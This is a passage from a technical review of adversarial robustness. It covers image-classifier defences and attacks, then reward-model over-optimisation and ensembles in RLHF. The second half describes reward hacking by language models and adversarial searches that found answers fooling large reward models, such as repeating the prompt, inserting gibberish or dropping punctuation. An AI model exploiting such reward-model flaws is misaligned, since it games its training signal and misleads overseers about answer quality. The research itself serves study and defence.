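| Computed on a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Longer attack with a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second strong attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

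AutoAttack had overestimated the defence's robustness for two main reasons. First, the random changes to the image made the loss vary between evaluations, so a single gradient was a poor guide to how the attack should alter the image. Averaging the gradients over many random draws corrected this. Second, CrossMax gave unhelpful gradients, probably because the predictor that determines the median changes as the attack proceeds. A plain average doesn't have this problem, and changes that fooled the average usually fooled CrossMax too.

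A simple check would have exposed the problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's final layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

Fort discovered that a bug in an earlier version of the re-evaluation allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version. They are based on 100 test images per data set, so they could be off by several percentage points, but that is far too little to restore the original claim. Zhang and colleagues could not test the version with added adversarial training, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 78% and 51%, because its networks were not public. The re-evaluation also casts doubt on CrossMax's 17-fold advantage over standard ensembling, which was measured with two of the attacks in AutoAttack. The standard ensemble's low accuracy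 still holds, because a stronger attack could only reduce it.

### Multi-step training and what an ensemble adds

Multi-step adversarial training replaces FGSM with an attack such as PGD, which recomputes the gradient of the loss after each small step. Training would have to distort the loss surface in many places to keep this attack from finding a weakness, which is harder than making the network robust. Producing each adversarial example with ten steps takes about ten times as much computation as with one.

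Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, summarised the results on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, in July 2026. These are the most robust networks under AutoAttack:

| Data set | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.6% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

By comparison, *Beyond Accuracy*, the 2025 study of 326 classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly all networks without special robustness. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so better networks may exist.

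All three networks in the table also use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step after training that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their mean. This step could mask gradients, as CrossMax did. *MeanSparse* tested a small network with an attack adapted to the method, which lowered the accuracy somewhat but left a significant improvement. That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because outside researchers broke *Ensemble everything everywhere* only after combining several adaptations.

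The top networks are single models, and there is little evidence that averaging several of them would help much. In *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (2018), two separately trained robust networks had a combined accuracy of 75.0% on normal CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75.1% for one network alone. The paper also reports little gain under attack.

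*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested eight robust networks, each with about 62% accuracy under attack. Choosing one of the eight at random for each prediction raised this by less than three percentage points. An attacker who must use the same altered image against all eight still causes an average error rate of at least 35%, compared with about 38% when attacking each network separately, so the networks share almost all of their weakness. Averaging their probabilities might do somewhat better than choosing one at random, but the paper did not test this in this experiment.

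More recent methods are designed to make the members differ. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained each member of an ensemble on attacks against the whole ensemble, giving extra weight to images where the other members disagreed. Their best version correctly classified 51.8% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, compared with 34.7% to 47.7% for six earlier ensemble methods. But the main comparison includes no single network, so it does not show how much the ensemble contributed. The average single entry on the leaderboard scored 53.4%.

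The combination looks much better in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which tested systems that detect network intrusions. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time against ordinary models, 25% against adversarially trained ones and 3% against an adversarially trained ensemble. However, the 25% is an average over several kinds of model, and the researchers built the ensemble from the most robust kind. That model alone scored 0.95 on their robustness index, against an average of 0.80, so much of the improvement may come from choosing it. The model was also built from decision trees, so the result may not apply to neural networks.

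Ensembling may be more useful for recovering accuracy on normal images. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020), an ensemble of eight networks trained against attacks of size 0.22 was as robust as one network trained against attacks of size 0.5, and its accuracy on normal images was 6.4% higher. Bunzel compared CIFAR-10 networks under the limit of 3.1% per colour value. The one with the highest accuracy on normal images combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, much as Kumar and colleagues did for natural shifts.

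### Ordinary unfamiliar inputs

If no change of up to 3.1% per colour value can make a network misclassify an image, faint sensor noise or a slight darkening within that limit can't either. This is a form of robustness to distribution shift, but it covers only small changes. Blur can alter the pixels along an edge by far more than 3.1%, and a picture from an unknown class isn't a slightly altered version of a correctly labelled one. This limitation is consistent with the earlier comparison of eleven pairs of networks, in which the adversarially trained ones were less accurate on corrupted photographs.

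Robustness to attacks can weaken when the data change. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained fake-image detectors on adversarial examples. In one setting, training on multi-step attacks reduced the attackers' success rate from 99.6% to 20.2%. Using examples from several attacks and models helped further, especially when the attacker's model had a different architecture. When the attacker and defender had trained on different data sets, the benefit shrank, and some attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time even after the most varied training.

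Good results on ordinary unfamiliar data are weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Those results are averages, and the changes that fool a network can be so rare that random noise almost never produces one. An attacker can still find one by following the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that methods very robust to out-of-distribution inputs are still extremely brittle under targeted attack. A deep ensemble can therefore be a sensible choice for blurred photographs but offer almost no security against an attacker.

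Protecting a network against attacks also lowers its accuracy when there is no attacker. The robust networks in Bunzel's summary were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on normal CIFAR-10 images than ordinary networks of the same architecture, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Someone who expects bad lighting but no attackers would usually do better with an ordinary ensemble.

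## Reward models for language models

A reward model scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Both failures in the 2017 claim affect it. The reward model is misspecified because its score only approximates what people want, and it faces out-of-distribution inputs because a language model trained to score highly soon produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Ensembles of reward models reduce the resulting damage, but their members share errors that averaging cannot remove. Adversarial training has also helped, though researchers have tested it mostly on single reward models.

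### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are human choices between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the first answer. Training minimises the NLL of the observed choices.

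Developers then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the language model's weights so that it generates high-scoring answers more often. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one, which limits how far the trained model's answers can drift from the original's.

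Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. In effect, the language model generates adversarial inputs for the reward model, with no limit on how much it may change the text. Over-optimisation begins when the true quality of the answers starts to fall while their score keeps rising.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a way to measure overoptimization without human judges. A large "gold" reward model defines true quality, and smaller reward models learn from its choices. The small models are misspecified if they cannot represent everything the gold model responds to. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result as a gold score that first rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and then declines.

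### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this design with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer that outputs the score. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the gold model's choices, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

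They combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one member badly overrates a faulty answer:

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Faulty | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The mean picks the faulty answer, while the other two rules pick the sound one.

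With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither of these cautious rules led to over-optimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages are less informative than the fact that the gold score stopped falling.

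Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final score. With noisy labels and no KL penalty, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when Coste and colleagues trained on the mean, but only about 20% when they penalised the variance. Training on the mean had evidently moved the language model towards answers that only some members scored too highly.

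An ensemble that needs less compute may do as well in this setting. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three separate output layers reached about the same gold score as three full reward models.

### Members with different pretraining

The gold-model results may be too favourable, because a gold model is itself a neural network and may not make the same mistakes as people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained on human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They also tested whether ensemble members need different pretraining.

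"Helping or Herding?" (Eisenstein et al., 2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. It then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per size and task. These were nearly equally accurate on in-distribution test data. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

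The reward models differed much more on answers selected for a high score. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries by its own score, it scored that summary 2.21 higher than a random one. Models from the same pretraining run scored it 1.96 higher, and models from other runs scored it 1.68 higher. Measured against models from other runs, the first model overrated its choice by 0.53, and models with the same pretraining repeated about half of that error. The gap did not disappear in larger models, although disagreement had shrunk with size in other tests.

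An ensemble of five members from different pretraining runs should therefore do better than five fine-tuned copies of one model, and it did. The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model with 11 billion parameters:

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
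| Five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually did at least about as well as the cautious rules. Coste and colleagues' results probably differed because they picked from 12,500 answers rather than 64, which gives far more opportunity to find one that a single member badly overrates.

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward model. These are the larger model's scores for summaries after training against the smallest reward models, with 220 million parameters each:

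| KL penalty | Single | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

In every column, weakening the penalty first improved results and then worsened them. Different pretraining delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

Size mattered more than ensembling here. On summaries, a single reward model with 770 million parameters scored 1.51, while an ensemble of five models of the smallest size, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, scored at most −0.25 under any combination rule. On assistant answers, the larger single model scored only slightly higher than the ensemble, 1.83 against 1.75. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, also finds that size and the choice of starting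 model matter most.

The larger reward model used for scoring was trained on the same preference data as the reward models being evaluated, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on this data, to compare the answers. Ensembles also did better in these comparisons, which showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's scores had.

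### Faults that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how reinforcement learning had changed the language models' outputs. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the human data were lists, compared with about half of the model's answers after training against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made errors less likely. Ensembling did not prevent these changes, because all the members of the ensemble rewarded them.

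Suppose a clear answer has a true quality of 1 and a padded list has a true quality of 0. Five reward models score the clear answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, but they all overrate lists by about 2 points, so they score the padded list 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. The list has the higher mean (2.0 against 1.0) and the higher minimum (1.9 against 0.9). The variance is 0.004 for both answers, so penalising it doesn't change the ranking.

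Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a general version. Let each member's error be a shared part c plus an independent part u of its own. With M members,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

If c and u each have a variance of 1, averaging five members reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.2, and their expected disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of u is only 0.1, disagreement falls to 0.08, but the error variance is still 1.02. Disagreement depends only on u, so it does not reflect c, which accounts for almost all of a large ensemble's error.

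No analysis of the scores alone can reveal c. If every member scores lists 2 points higher than other answers, either lists are 2 points better or every member overrates them by 2 points, and the scores are identical in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for training. If the members' errors average out, the language model trained on the ensemble approaches the one that the true reward would produce as the ensemble grows. If the members share a bias, it instead approaches the one that the biased reward would produce.

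Afrin and Shihab also tested five existing reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Selecting by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, compared with about 7.2% for a typical single reward model. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so both methods missed most of the problems they could have got right. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean. In a separate test, four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That number may be too low, because another reward model served as the standard of quality, and its errors would look like errors shared by all four.

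Some shared errors come from the reward models' underlying language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Google's Gemma preferred variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama preferred variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The difference was already present in Gemma and Llama themselves. In the researchers' own training runs, mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

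An ensemble built entirely on Gemma would probably share Gemma's bias, and adding members fine-tuned with different seeds would not expose it. Mixing base models might expose it, but Christian and colleagues did not test ensembles. Even the members that Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained separately still rewarded the same habits, perhaps because they had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same collection of web text.

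### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement to find training examples. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate language model to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. An answer earns

$$r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y)$$

if the target's score r₁ is above its average for ordinary answers to that prompt, and a much lower reward otherwise. Both scores are normalised, and λ is between 8 and 12.

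The large λ makes the search favour answers that the second model scores poorly. With λ = 10, an answer that the two models score 3 and 0 gets 3, while an answer scored 1 and −1.5 gets 16. With equal weights they would get 3 and 2.5, and the search would favour the first answer, which the second model scores as average and may be good. Using equal weights reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 16% in a test with a gold model.

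A filter then keeps only answers whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues treat these answers as out-of-distribution and probably bad. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on answers from the search (−0.70). This is an argument against penalising disagreement throughout training, as Coste and colleagues did, because most of the penalty on ordinary answers would be noise.

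The attack worked on large, highly ranked reward models. Human judges agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 100% of the tested pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Nvidia's smaller model to text with gibberish in the middle, and Nvidia's larger model to answers without punctuation.

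To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 comparisons to its training data. Each comparison marked an ordinary answer with an above-average score as preferred and an answer from the search as rejected. They retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. Adding many more examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

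Adv-RM can generate entirely new answers, whereas the 2017 recipe makes only small changes that preserve the label. Its answers therefore reach the unfamiliar regions where the language model will end up. Because a new answer has no original label, Adv-RM infers one from disagreement between reward models, and that label will be wrong if the second reward model has misjudged a good answer.

### Comparison with ensembles

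In the test with a gold model, language models trained against Adv-RM's reward model did at least as well as those trained against a single ordinary reward model, the mean of an ensemble, or that mean minus the standard deviation. Their peak scores were only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that their scores declined less afterwards. With human preferences, training kept improving on the original language model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model.

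One alternative, a useful control, adds comparisons with random answers to other prompts, which are unfamiliar for the given prompt but not adversarial. This worked well, but training was much more stable with Adv-RM, so searching for adversarial answers seems to matter.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses bad answers that all the reward models overrate. In the list example, both models score the padded list about 2, so the search gets a reward of about −18 for it and avoids it. Adversarial training of this kind corrects errors that averaging could also reduce, but not errors that the models share. The method also takes about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues did not train an ensemble of adversarially trained reward models, so their results do not show what adversarial training adds to averaging.

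### Small edits and newer searches

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested methods closer to the 2017 recipe on single reward models. One method takes a single gradient step on the vectors that represent the words and keeps the original preference label. Others edit the text or insert an unrelated sentence, and penalise the reward model if the score rises. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. In the first two columns, an attack succeeded if up to 512 rounds of edits made a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. In the last column, it succeeded if an unrelated sentence raised an answer's score.

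| Training | Typos and word changes | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| One gradient step | 89.0% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several methods combined | 62.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The gradient step helped only a little. Combining methods helped more, but an attacker with enough attempts could still almost always succeed by swapping in plausible words.

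The combined training also improved RLHF, although a language model is not limited to small edits. An AI judge preferred answers from the language model trained against the more robust reward model in 46% of comparisons and answers from the one trained against the ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%, with the rest tied. The first language model also drifted less from its starting point. Tamber and colleagues interpret this as less reward hacking, but the gain is modest, and the judge could share some of the reward models' errors.

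*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies adversarial training to models that score each step of a solution. Language models guided by the resulting reward models solved 3.4 percentage points more problems than those guided by the strongest earlier trained model, and 5.3 points more on a benchmark outside the training distribution. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to guide the search for answers it rates incorrectly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) looks for signs of exploitation in the reward model's internal representations while the language model is being trained. A method that doesn't depend on disagreement among ensemble members could in principle catch a fault that they all reward.
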